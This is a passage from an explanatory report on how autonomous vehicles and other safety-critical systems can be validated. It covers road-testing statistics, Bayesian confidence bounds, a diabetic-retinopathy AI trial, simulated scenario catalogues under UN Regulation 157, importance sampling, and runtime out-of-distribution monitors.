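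Even a good car would often fail this test. Over 275 million miles, a car as safe as the average driver would be involved in three deaths on average and have a 5 per cent chance of none. A car twice as safe would have a 22 per cent chance of passing, and one ten times as safe a 74 per cent chance. A developer whose car is only moderately safer than human drivers should therefore expect deaths during the test and compare the car's death rate with the human rate instead. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that the RAND method requires about 5 billion miles for a car that is 20 per cent safer. Around 43 people would die over that distance, compared with about 54 at the human rate. The hundred cars would need more than 200 years to drive that far.

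Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a car goes on sale. In a mailing-list discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability specialist, still defended that conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is the distance driven without an accident.

### Attempts to shorten the test

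Aviation engineers met the same obstacle decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten.

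One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. The program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers removed one bug, and on fewer than one in a thousand after they removed six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after they removed 23 bugs, but at ten inputs per second the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

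Frequent faults show up first in testing, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give an example from a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70, so each gain in reliability required proportionally more testing. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and they see no way to rule this out by testing except another long run without failures.

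Butler and Finelli found one exception. A system that receives one input a day, and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per input, would need about 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.14 million. The amount of testing depends on how many decisions the system must make, not on how many hours it operates. The freight train in the earlier calculation therefore needs less testing, because it faces only two demands a day. To meet its target, it may miss no more than one obstacle in about 830,000, so engineers would need to test it on some 2.5 million obstacles without a miss. A city car with the same target and one demand per second would need to handle 108 billion demands without a failure.

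Testing for misses shared by the train's three modules requires the same 2.5 million obstacles, so redundancy does not reduce the evidence needed. Butler and Finelli also warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone has to check that every answer is correct.

### What belief before the test can add

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a person could reasonably believe about a system after seeing it work. If they start with no opinion about its reliability, and it runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will survive another t hours is:

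P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and there is no other evidence of its reliability, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and about a one in a thousand chance of running a million. Anyone who wants strong confidence after a short test must therefore already be confident before it starts.

Past success with the same development method adds only limited evidence. If we start with no opinion about a method and all n systems built with it have succeeded, the expected chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target. Proof can add more, but in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no problem small and well understood enough for proof to settle it almost completely. Line 14, which opened five years later,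 is perhaps the best candidate, although a proof of its software cannot rule out physical faults like the broken cable in Yokohama.

They advised designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. They cite a British guideline for nuclear power stations under which engineers could never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability has to come from separate safety equipment. Testing can show that software meets this limit, since 30,000 demands without a failure would be enough evidence.

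### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian calculation expresses belief before a test numerically, then updates it with the test results. The usual approach needs a complete curve showing how plausible every possible failure rate is. Few people could justify such a curve, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the curve's shape. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the car meets its design goal". It then uses whichever curve consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result.

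Let ε be the design goal, θ the confidence that the car meets it, and p the less demanding rate that the test is meant to support. If the test produces no failures, the worst case is a car that either only just meets the goal or is only just worse than p. The odds in favour of the claim after n miles are then:

odds = θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate of 2013 and ε to a hundredth of that. Prior confidence of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1, so the test only has to multiply the odds by 2.1. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. With 10 per cent prior confidence, the test has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. Starting at even odds takes about 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure.

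This reduction in road testing depends on strong prior confidence. To conclude that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, the assessor must be 90 per cent sure before the road test that it is at least 100 times safer. An assessor who was 95 per cent sure would need no road test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simulation, experience of similar designs, and simple safety functions that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Train protection is a good example of such functions. In a city, however, even a simple emergency-braking function has to perceive a pedestrian before it can brake, so its reliability is hard to establish for the same reasons that made the prior evidence necessary.

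By the same theorem, one death during the test raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. The increase is so large because the starting belief includes the possibility that the car is almost perfect. A death is so unlikely with such a car that the worst-case calculation shifts nearly all the weight to the unsafe alternative. Also, no amount of flawless driving can support a claim that the car is safer than the original goal. These limits are strict, but they prevent a hopeful assessor from concluding more than the evidence supports.

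### What has to stay the same

All these calculations use past operation to predict future operation. They rely on four assumptions, which hold to different degrees in narrow and wide domains:

| Assumption | Closed metro | City car with frequent updates |
|---|---|---|
| The system does not change | Largely true, as on line 14 | False: an update may change which objects the network misses |
| The operational profile does not change | Largely true: the track, stations and timetable stay much the same | Often false: seasons, roadworks, new districts and other drivers' habits all change it |
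| Trials are independent | Roughly true, though a flood or power cut can affect several trains | Doubtful: one snowstorm or street festival can affect the whole fleet |
| Someone notices every failure | Only if engineers build in the checks | True for serious crashes, but not for a missed pedestrian who happens to step back |

Updates cause the most obvious difficulty. If a fleet drove 10 million miles a month and each new version had to start from zero, the developer could not change the software for more than two years while it accumulated 275 million miles. Discarding the earlier evidence seems wasteful, so Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of it can carry over. If the old version has completed its 69 million miles and the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident, it needs another 19 million,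 and at 80 per cent it needs 170 million. At 80 per cent, a very long flawless record for the old version eventually increases the number of miles the new one needs, because the record also supports the possibility that the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one isn't.

Developers sometimes cite a fall in disengagements, which are occasions when a human safety driver takes over. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted growth models to 51 months of disengagement data from the robotaxi company Waymo, whose software kept changing during that time. They recommend the models for planning tests, but the models are a poor basis for a safety claim because a downward trend can hide a bad update. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes a similar position and calls for some road testing of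 every software version.

A changed operational profile can make a good record misleading even when the software stays the same. Suppose a car causes one crash in every 10,000 miles of driving in snow and none otherwise. After 10 million dry miles without a crash, the zero-failure bound gives a rate below 3 × 10⁻⁷ per mile. In a place where 1 per cent of driving is in snow, the true rate is 10⁻⁶ per mile, more than three times that bound. The same problem arises when a company takes its cars to a new city.

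Failures can go unnoticed in narrow domains too, as the false status report in Yokohama showed. An obstacle detector could miss branches on the track a hundred times without anyone knowing, if the train pushed them aside each time. Counting only collisions would make the detector look much more reliable than it is.

### A trial with 900 patients

Statistics can be enough when the tolerable error rate is high and the domain stays fixed. One example is IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic damage. It was the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. The evidence came from a trial reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

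The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and 819 of them had fully analysable results. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it detects, was 87.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2). Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears, was 90.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 88.3 to 92.7).

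Before the trial, the researchers planned to rule out a sensitivity below 75 per cent and a specificity below 77.5 per cent, and both intervals lie above those limits. The paper also states that sensitivity exceeded a target of 85 per cent. The estimate did, but its interval extends below 85 per cent, so the true sensitivity may be lower than the target.

The company that makes IDx-DR paid for the trial and employed some of the researchers, but the design limited the company's influence. An outside firm locked the software beforehand and barred the company from it until the end. All sites used the same camera model and took the same four views, and the operators had four hours of training. If the images were poor, the system prompted staff to retake them, and if they were still poor, staff used drops to widen the pupils. A specialist reading centre then judged every patient from separate,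 more detailed images without knowing the system's answer. The trial therefore met the four assumptions unusually well: the software did not change, the procedure standardised the inputs, each patient was a separate case, and the reading centre would notice a missed diagnosis.

The operational profile needed a correction because the researchers recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar halfway through the trial to find enough people with the disease. They adjusted the specificity to allow for this.

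Even here, changing the domain caused problems. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital. They never widened the pupils, did not retake rejected images, and sometimes used a second type of camera. IDx-DR produced a result for only 63.4 per cent of patients, and for 32 per cent of those with pupils narrower than 3 mm. Its results matched an eye specialist's four-level grading exactly in 54.2 per cent of cases, overestimated the disease in 41.0 per cent and underestimated it in 4.8 per cent. Exact agreement on four levels is a harder test than the trial's yes-or-no question, so these figures do not show that the trial was wrong, but they do show how much its results depended on the camera, the pupils and the chance to retake images.

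The trial could be small because the system was allowed to miss about one case in eight. Guidelines call for another examination within a year, and in earlier studies eye specialists using a standard examination had found between 33 and 73 per cent of cases. With 198 people who had the disease, the uncertainty was about five percentage points either way, which was enough to rule out a detection rate of 75 per cent. If the FDA had required fewer than one missed case in a million, the researchers would have needed 3 million people with the disease and no misses. If the same share of participants had the disease as in the trial, they would have had to examine about 12 million people with the same camera and the same locked software.

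The required failure rate matters as much as the width of the domain. Testing can establish the error rate of IDx-DR, which works from photographs, but not that of a metro's protection system, which works from only a few numbers. Zhao and colleagues consider an agricultural or industrial vehicle that operates in a restricted area and is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles. About 3,000 miles without a failure would support the claim that it meets this rate, or fewer than 1,000 if there is strong prior evidence. A city car has to keep deaths below about one in 90 million miles while street conditions and its own software keep changing. A large fleet can measure its rate of minor crashes much sooner, but a low rate of minor crashes does not by itself establish a low rate of fatal ones.

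## Can a catalogue of simulated scenarios cover a city?

Test driving takes so many miles because most of them are uneventful. Scenario-based testing skips those miles. Engineers list situations in which a car could crash, such as another car cutting in, and run each one in a simulator many times with different speeds and distances. The list can be short for a motorway, but for a city it grows so fast that nobody can run every combination, and engineers have no sure way to tell whether the list is complete.

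### From a description to a test

Engineers usually write scenarios at three levels of detail, which Menzel and colleagues defined in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018). A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a slower car moves into the lane ahead". A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, such as 20 to 60 km/h for the automated car's speed, 2 to 60 metres for the gap, and 0.2 to 2 metres per second for the other car's sideways speed. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each quantity, and is the only kind that can be run as a test. Because the ranges are continuous, one logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones.

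In *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*, Ničković (2026) includes a fourth, "abstract" level between the functional and logical levels. According to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025), engineers first needed concrete scenarios to specify traffic for simulators, and logical scenarios came later as a way to generate many concrete ones.

A concrete scenario becomes a test only when someone adds a pass criterion. "No collision" is too strict, because no car can avoid another that swerves in one metre ahead of it. The criterion has to count only the collisions that a good driver would have avoided.

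### Which motorway collisions count as preventable

UN Regulation No. 157 draws this line for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. The original version covered speeds up to 60 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021). The later text from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle regulations, allows up to 130 km/h.

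The regulation identifies three critical scenarios. In a cut-in, another vehicle suddenly merges in front of the automated car. In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane and may reveal a stationary one. In the third, the vehicle ahead brakes hard.

For cut-ins there is a formula. Let v be the closing speed in metres per second, and let the time to collision (TTC) be the gap divided by v. The system has to avoid a collision if, when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking:

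TTC > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

The rule applies if the other car keeps a constant, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Suppose the automated car drives at 60 km/h and the other at 40 km/h. The gap between them shrinks at 5.56 metres per second, so the limit is about 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. The formula includes 0.35 seconds before the system brakes, during which the gap shrinks by 1.9 metres. Braking at 6 m/s² then slows the automated car to the other car's speed while the gap shrinks by another 2.6 metres.

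An annex also describes two simulated drivers, either of which can serve as guidance on what a competent and careful human could prevent. The two can give different results on whether the same cut-in is preventable. Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide drifts sideways at 1 metre per second out of a lane 3.5 metres wide, and the gap is 5 metres when its tyre is 0.3 metres over the marking.

The first simulated driver doesn't notice the other car drifting until that car is 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, because cars normally wander that much. Recognising the risk takes 0.4 seconds, and another 0.75 seconds pass before braking starts. The brakes need 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s². In total, this driver needs 10 metres to stop closing on the other car. The gap was 9 metres when the drift became noticeable, so the cars collide at a relative speed of about 14 km/h, and the collision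 counts as unpreventable.

The second simulated driver anticipates danger, reacting when the sideways movement begins if the two cars are on course to meet, and braking in proportion to the risk. The model assesses that risk using two distances similar to the safe distance in RSS, one for comfortable braking at 4 m/s² and one for hard braking at 6 m/s². In the example, the gap was 11.1 metres when the movement began and this driver needs at most 8.9 metres, so the collision counts as preventable.

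The formula gives the same result as the second driver here, since 5 metres is more than 4.5. UNECE expects that automated systems will prevent some collisions that the simulated humans cannot. The braking scenario also requires this. At 60 km/h, the system has to stay at least 26.7 metres behind the car ahead and avoid hitting it even if that car brakes fully. If the car braked at 1 g, the first simulated driver would need a gap of about 28 metres, so the system would have to react roughly a tenth of a second faster than that driver.

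Engineers can cover these scenarios quite densely. A cut-in on a dry, straight road depends mainly on the two cars' speeds, the gap between them and the sideways speed of the car cutting in. Twenty values of each make 160,000 concrete scenarios. If each takes a minute to run, a hundred machines could run them all in little more than a day. Recordings of real traffic can supply realistic values. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), for example, provides concrete scenarios for this regulation taken from recorded motorway traffic.

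A restricted domain makes such a short list possible. The pedestrian requirement, for example, covers an unobstructed person crossing at no more than 5 km/h, and the system has to avoid a collision only at vehicle speeds up to 60 km/h. Above that, it needs only "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". UNECE recognises that systems may not fully meet the collision requirements outside the conditions it describes. Regulators reduced the domain further when lane changes raised a difficulty. A supplement reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) limits regular lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle.

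### A billion combinations

A city needs more attributes. A modest list might have 15, such as road layout, light, rain, parked vehicles and the nearest pedestrian's age. With four values each, they give 4¹⁵ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. At a minute per simulation, one machine would take about 2,000 years to run them all. Ten thousand machines could finish in about 75 days, but they would have to start again after a software update, and a sixteenth attribute would raise the time to about 300 days.

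Combinatorial testing reduces the number by assuming that most faults depend on only a few conditions at once. In pairwise testing, every pair of values appears together in at least one test. With three yes-or-no conditions there are eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Rain | Night | Roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
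| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

The 15 city attributes have 1,680 pairs of values. One test covers 105 of them, and a few dozen well-chosen tests cover them all. Covering every set of three values takes at least 64 tests, and covering every set of six takes at least 4,096. Even several thousand tests are practical to run, and engineers have begun to combine the method with others. Wotawa (2022) described finding critical scenarios by using it with an ontology, a structured description of the things on a road and how they relate. The paper also described genetic algorithms that search for such scenarios.

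Pairwise tests can miss any failure that needs three conditions together. The table above never combines rain, night and roadworks, so a car that fails only when all three occur would pass all four tests. In the 15-attribute example, a particular set of four values occurs in one of every 256 combinations. Forty tests chosen to cover pairs would have less than a one-in-six chance of including it, unless the testers aimed for it.

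Higher orders do not cover values between the ones on the list. In the motorway example, the first simulated driver avoids a crash with a gap of 6 metres but not with 5. A tester who tried gaps of 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres would see no crash. It is also risky to assume that easier cases are safe once a harder one passes. The locomotive software detected small cubes but missed the largest ones.

The catalogue also has to change when the car's software changes. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, describe a test in which a car moves into a gap between two others. One software version leaves too little room, so the test reveals a fault. A more cautious version never enters the gap, so the same test no longer examines a lane change. A recorded drive that tests one version well can therefore be useless for the next.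 Hauer and colleagues recommend generating new tests for each version and aiming at the extremes of each scenario type, where they expect failures to be more likely.

### When is the list complete?

A combination test can only combine attributes and scenario types that are already on the list. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) propose ways to measure whether scenarios collected from driving data cover the relevant aspects of an ODD. But a database could cover every attribute in a written ODD and still lack a situation that nobody thought to describe.

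Hauer and colleagues look for missing situations using the coupon-collector problem, which is to work out how many stickers someone must draw at random to complete an album. With six equally common stickers, the average is 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) = 14.7. Traffic scenarios are not equally common. If 90 per cent of recorded scenarios are ordinary car-following, 9 per cent are cut-ins and 1 per cent involve an animal on the road, it takes 101 recordings on average to see all three types. Seeing the animal alone takes 100, so the total depends almost entirely on the rarest type.

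The method therefore adds a hypothetical unseen type to the list and estimates how much data would probably have revealed it. If its probability is p per recorded scenario, the chance of missing it in S independent recordings is:

P(missed) = (1 − p)^S

For p = 0.0001 and a 1 per cent chance of missing it, S is about 46,050. This is the zero-failure bound again, with new scenario types in place of failures. Hauer and colleagues also require every known type to appear, and their simulation gives 46,561. In their example, a company has 50,000 recorded motorway scenarios of 45 types, so it can call the list complete for types with p of at least 0.0001. For types ten times rarer they calculate 512,982 recordings, so the company would have to keep collecting. The simple formula gives only about 460,500 for that case, which matches their two city examples but not their two motorway ones. Three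 of their four frequency distributions are fictional, so the results illustrate the method and are not measurements of traffic.

A catalogue that is "complete" in this sense can still omit scenario types that a fleet could meet many times a day. If a scenario lasts ten seconds on average, a type with a probability just below 0.0001 can occur about once every 28 hours of driving. To rule out having missed a type that occurs once in a million hours, with the same 1 per cent chance of error, a company would have to record and classify about 4.6 million hours of driving.

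The answer also depends on how finely people divide traffic into types. If the only type is "driving", one recording completes the list. One of Hauer and colleagues' city examples comes from real data sorted into six types that other researchers had chosen by hand, so no seventh type could appear. Rossberg (2026) points out that adding types lowers the probability of each, so completing the list takes more data. Broad types are easier to complete, but each one can contain situations that a car handles quite differently.

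Hauer and colleagues add that the samples must be independent and come from the right places. More data from flat country will probably not reveal what happens on mountain roads.

### Rare surprises and the limits of fixing them

Even an incomplete list might be good enough if it missed only a few situations. To show why it may miss many, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, compared two imaginary worlds in a talk at a NASA workshop (Koopman, 2018). In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles.

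If there were 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, engineers would see each kind about ten times in a billion miles of testing. With luck, they would have fixed them all by then.

In the other case, there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing reveals about 1,000 of them. If engineers fix all of those perfectly, 99,000 remain, and the car still meets a surprise about every 1.01 million miles, only 1 per cent less often than before.

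Koopman suggests that this heavy tail, a large number of individually rare events, may exist, but he has not measured it. A developer can get some idea of whether it does from its own test records. If the tail is heavy, nearly every surprise late in the test is the first of its kind, whereas otherwise most repeat earlier ones. The developer can use Good–Turing estimation to estimate how much of the remaining risk comes from unseen kinds of surprise, based on the share of recorded surprises whose kind has occurred only once.

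This check again depends on what counts as a kind. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflected red lights is an edge case for a robotaxi. A person would plainly see a child, but for a neural network the scene may be a new problem or an easy one.

The argument is weaker if one repair also prevents failures that nobody has seen yet. Retraining a network on images of a few children in raincoats might help it recognise many other unusual pedestrians. To halve the surprise rate in the second world, each of the thousand repairs would have to remove about 50 kinds of surprise on average, without adding new ones. That might happen, but a developer would need evidence from data not used in the repairs. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman agrees that generalising from observed data will help,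 but warns that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never reach acceptable safety, and that cars will also need a way to detect surprises as they occur.

### Searching for rare crashes

Simulated driving has the same inefficiency as real driving if the traffic behaves naturally. Liu and Feng (2022) explain in *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles* that dangerous events are so rare that most data contain almost no information about them. Importance sampling makes these events more common in the simulator and then corrects the result for their increased frequency.

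Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in one encounter per million, and the car under test crashes in a fifth of them. The true crash rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter, so natural simulation would need about 150 million runs to produce 30 crashes. Now the tester makes the dangerous cut-in occur in one run out of 100. Ten thousand runs produce about 100 cut-ins and 20 crashes. Because the tester made the event 10,000 times too common, each crash counts as only 1/10,000 of a crash:

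estimated rate = 20 × (1/10,000) / 10,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁷

In real traffic, a crash may depend on what several vehicles do over many seconds, and it is hard to know which manoeuvres to make more common. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to select them. The surrounding vehicles normally drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network sets the probability that the most critical vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The researchers weight each crash by how likely its whole sequence of manoeuvres would be in natural traffic.

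The network is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward. Ordinary training failed because nearly every moment was harmless and gave the network no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues removed the harmless moments and joined up the critical ones, hence "dense" in the title. In one experiment, this discarded 80.5 per cent of the complete runs and 99.3 per cent of all time steps, and the training then worked.

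The main test used a simulated two-lane motorway 400 metres long. The car crashed in about one run out of 6 million in natural traffic and one out of 310 with the trained vehicles. After weighting, the two methods gave the same crash rate within the precision of the experiment. The table compares how many tests each needs to estimate the rate to within 30 per cent:

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
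|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the last two rows, a real car drove on an empty track and reacted to traffic that existed only in a simulator. This tests the car's decisions and its actual brakes and steering, but not whether its lidar would have detected the other vehicles, because they weren't there to reflect its pulses.

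An alternative version of the training, in which the network learned from traffic it was controlling, produced a crash rate that was too low. The researchers could recognise the error because they had results from about 234 million runs with natural traffic to compare it with. A developer who used the method to avoid those runs would have to find the error some other way.

### Events outside the traffic model

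Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the crash rate in the simulated natural traffic. Their method produces the estimate faster, but doesn't correct for differences between the simulated traffic and the road. In the small example above, the weight of 1/10,000 is correct only if one encounter per million contains a dangerous cut-in. In a city where five per million do, the true crash rate is five times the estimate.

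An event missing from the traffic model is a worse problem. Suppose the model contains no horses, and a tester deliberately puts one on the simulated road, where the car hits it. The model gives horses zero probability, so the crash has zero weight and the estimated crash rate does not change. The tester has found a real fault but needs evidence from outside the simulator to judge how much it matters.

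Feng and colleagues refer to a scheme that describes traffic in six layers, but they mainly model two of them, road geometry and moving objects, which here are vehicles. They leave weather and other conditions for later work. Their simulated car crashed about 6 × 10⁻⁷ times per mile on the 400-metre motorway, about a third of the 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ they give for average American drivers. The comparison does not show that the car is safer than people, because the drivers also had to cope with rain, pedestrians and everything else on ordinary roads.

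Learned simulators, which are neural networks trained on recordings to generate what happens next or what the sensors would record, could supply some of this variety. The camera model by Akinwande and colleagues is a small example. A larger generator might combine elements of separate recordings to put a horse on a street where no test car had recorded one. Engineers could use such scenes to search for faults, but could not learn from them how often horses appear on that street. A generated horse might also differ from a real one in the features that the car's network uses.

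### Does a simulated pass count on the road?

Errors in the simulator's physics can also change whether a scenario passes. In the cut-in example, a simulated car that brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds needs a gap of 4.5 metres. If a wet road limits the real car to 5 m/s², it needs 5.0 metres. Every cut-in with a gap between 4.5 and 5.0 metres would pass in the simulator but end in a crash on the road. A further delay of 0.1 seconds would add another 0.6 metres to the gap the real car needs.

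Engineers can measure such gaps by driving a manoeuvre on a test track, repeating it in the simulator and comparing the results. Testing brakes this way requires only a few instruments and a wet surface. Camera images are harder to compare, because two images can look alike to a person and still produce different outputs from a network. Engineers can compare the network's behaviour on real and simulated images, as the safe.trAIn project required, but only for situations where they have real images.

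A simulator also needs to be only as accurate as each test requires. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) takes this approach. A test of lane-keeping on a dry road, for example, may not need a model of raindrops on the lens. But someone has to decide what each scenario requires, and in a city they may fail to anticipate an important detail.

Making tests more valid can make them less able to find faults. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared test methods on both criteria and found that many do not satisfy both. A search program can produce any number of crashes if it can make other drivers behave impossibly. Limiting it to recorded behaviour makes the crashes more believable, but prevents it from going far beyond what the recordings contain.

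Accelerated testing makes this problem worse because nearly all of the simulated time is in the moments just before a crash. The simulator has to be most accurate in those moments, but engineers have the fewest real recordings of them to check it against.

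## Can a system detect that it has left its domain and stop safely?

Even if engineers cannot list every situation in a city, a car might still be safe if it could recognise situations it could not handle and respond safely. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether a system is within its domain or its safe limits. It helps only if the system has a safe state to enter when the monitor detects a problem. In a city, both reliable detection and a safe state are hard to provide.

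### What a runtime monitor can check

The simplest monitors compare measurements with limits. A robotaxi can check its position against a map of the permitted area, its speed against a maximum, and the rainfall against a limit in millimetres per hour. Engineers can write these checks as ordinary rules and verify them as they would a train protection system. The remaining difficulty is timing, because route planning can keep a car inside its permitted area, but a cloudburst can exceed the rain limit while the car is in the middle of a junction.

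A horse can walk onto a permitted road on a dry day, when every measurement is within its limits. Engineers use out-of-distribution detection to catch such cases. It compares new sensor data with the network's training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

A network can also give wrong answers on familiar data, such as when it misses an ordinary pedestrian in good light. A monitor can look for such errors by comparing the network's answer with earlier images, other sensors or a map. In the Tempe collision, a monitor could have treated the software's changing classifications of the pedestrian as a warning. The network's confidence is a poor substitute for these comparisons, because it can be very high even when the answer is wrong.

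*Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) compares the lane markings and landmarks a car detects with those on a detailed map. A Bayesian network, a model of how causes and observations affect each other's probabilities, then combines this evidence with what engineers learned about the system's failures in testing. This can reveal that the car has lost track of its lane but, like the signal map in the shunting yard, it cannot reveal that the car has missed a person.

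### Measuring how unfamiliar an image is

One common out-of-distribution method uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a group relative to the group's spread. It has four steps:

- Engineers run the training images through the network and record the numbers that one of its last layers produces for each image. These numbers are the image's features.
- For each class, such as "pedestrian", they calculate the average features and how much the features vary, separately and together.
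- For each new image, the monitor calculates the distance to every class average and keeps the smallest.
- If that distance exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. Engineers choose the threshold using familiar images that they held back from training.

Suppose there are only two features, z₁ and z₂, which vary independently. If a class has averages μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the distance is:

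d = √( ((z₁ − μ₁)/s₁)² + ((z₂ − μ₂)/s₂)² )

Suppose pedestrian images have two features, with averages of 4 and 2 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. An image with features 5 and 2.5 is at distance √(1 + 1), or about 1.4, and one with features 4 and 4 is at distance √(0 + 16) = 4. If the features follow a bell curve, 1 per cent of pedestrian images lie beyond a distance of about 3.03. A threshold of 3.03 therefore accepts the first image and flags the second, assuming that no other class is closer.

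This resembles the method of Christensen and colleagues, which scores a new condition by its closeness to recorded ones. Here the axes come from the network instead, so nobody has to think of logging water on the lens. But the network learned its features to separate its classes, and it may discard the details that make an image strange. If it classifies a painting on a wall as a bus, the painting may have typical bus features and raise no alarm.

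Researchers test detectors by mixing familiar images with images from other collections. A common score is the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold is set to let through 95 per cent of familiar ones. This threshold works for comparing methods, but it causes false alarms on 5 per cent of familiar images, or one every two seconds on average for a camera taking ten images a second.

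The proportion of missed images is even harder to apply to real streets because it depends on which unfamiliar images the researchers chose. A photograph of a carpet is easier to recognize as unfamiliar than a traffic scene with a new kind of scooter. Engineers would need a representative sample of situations that nobody has thought of, which they have no way to collect.

### A hundred false alarms for each true one

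Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if it is looking for something rare. Suppose that one situation in 10,000 lies outside the domain. The detector catches 95 per cent of those and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others. In a million situations, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Inside the domain | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

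There are about 105 false alarms for each true one. If a situation lasts ten seconds on average, a car raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes and a true one about every 29 hours, and it misses a situation outside its domain about every 560 hours. A taxi that stopped at every alarm would needlessly interrupt most longer journeys, and passengers would soon stop using it. A person reviewing the alarms instead would see about a hundred harmless scenes for each dangerous one and might start approving them without looking carefully.

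Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more unfamiliar situations. To get down to about one false alarm for each true alarm, the detector would have to flag only 0.01 per cent of familiar situations. In the two-feature example, that means raising the threshold from 3.03 to about 4.29, so the detector would no longer flag the strange image at distance 4.

Combining two checks works better if they err independently. If a second monitor has the same error rates and the system responds only when both raise an alarm, the chance that the car is outside its domain when the system responds rises from about 1 to 47 per cent. The pair would catch 90 per cent of the dangerous situations instead of 95. But low sun could easily confuse both monitors at once, just as it could confuse the freight train's camera channels.

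### Where stopping is safe

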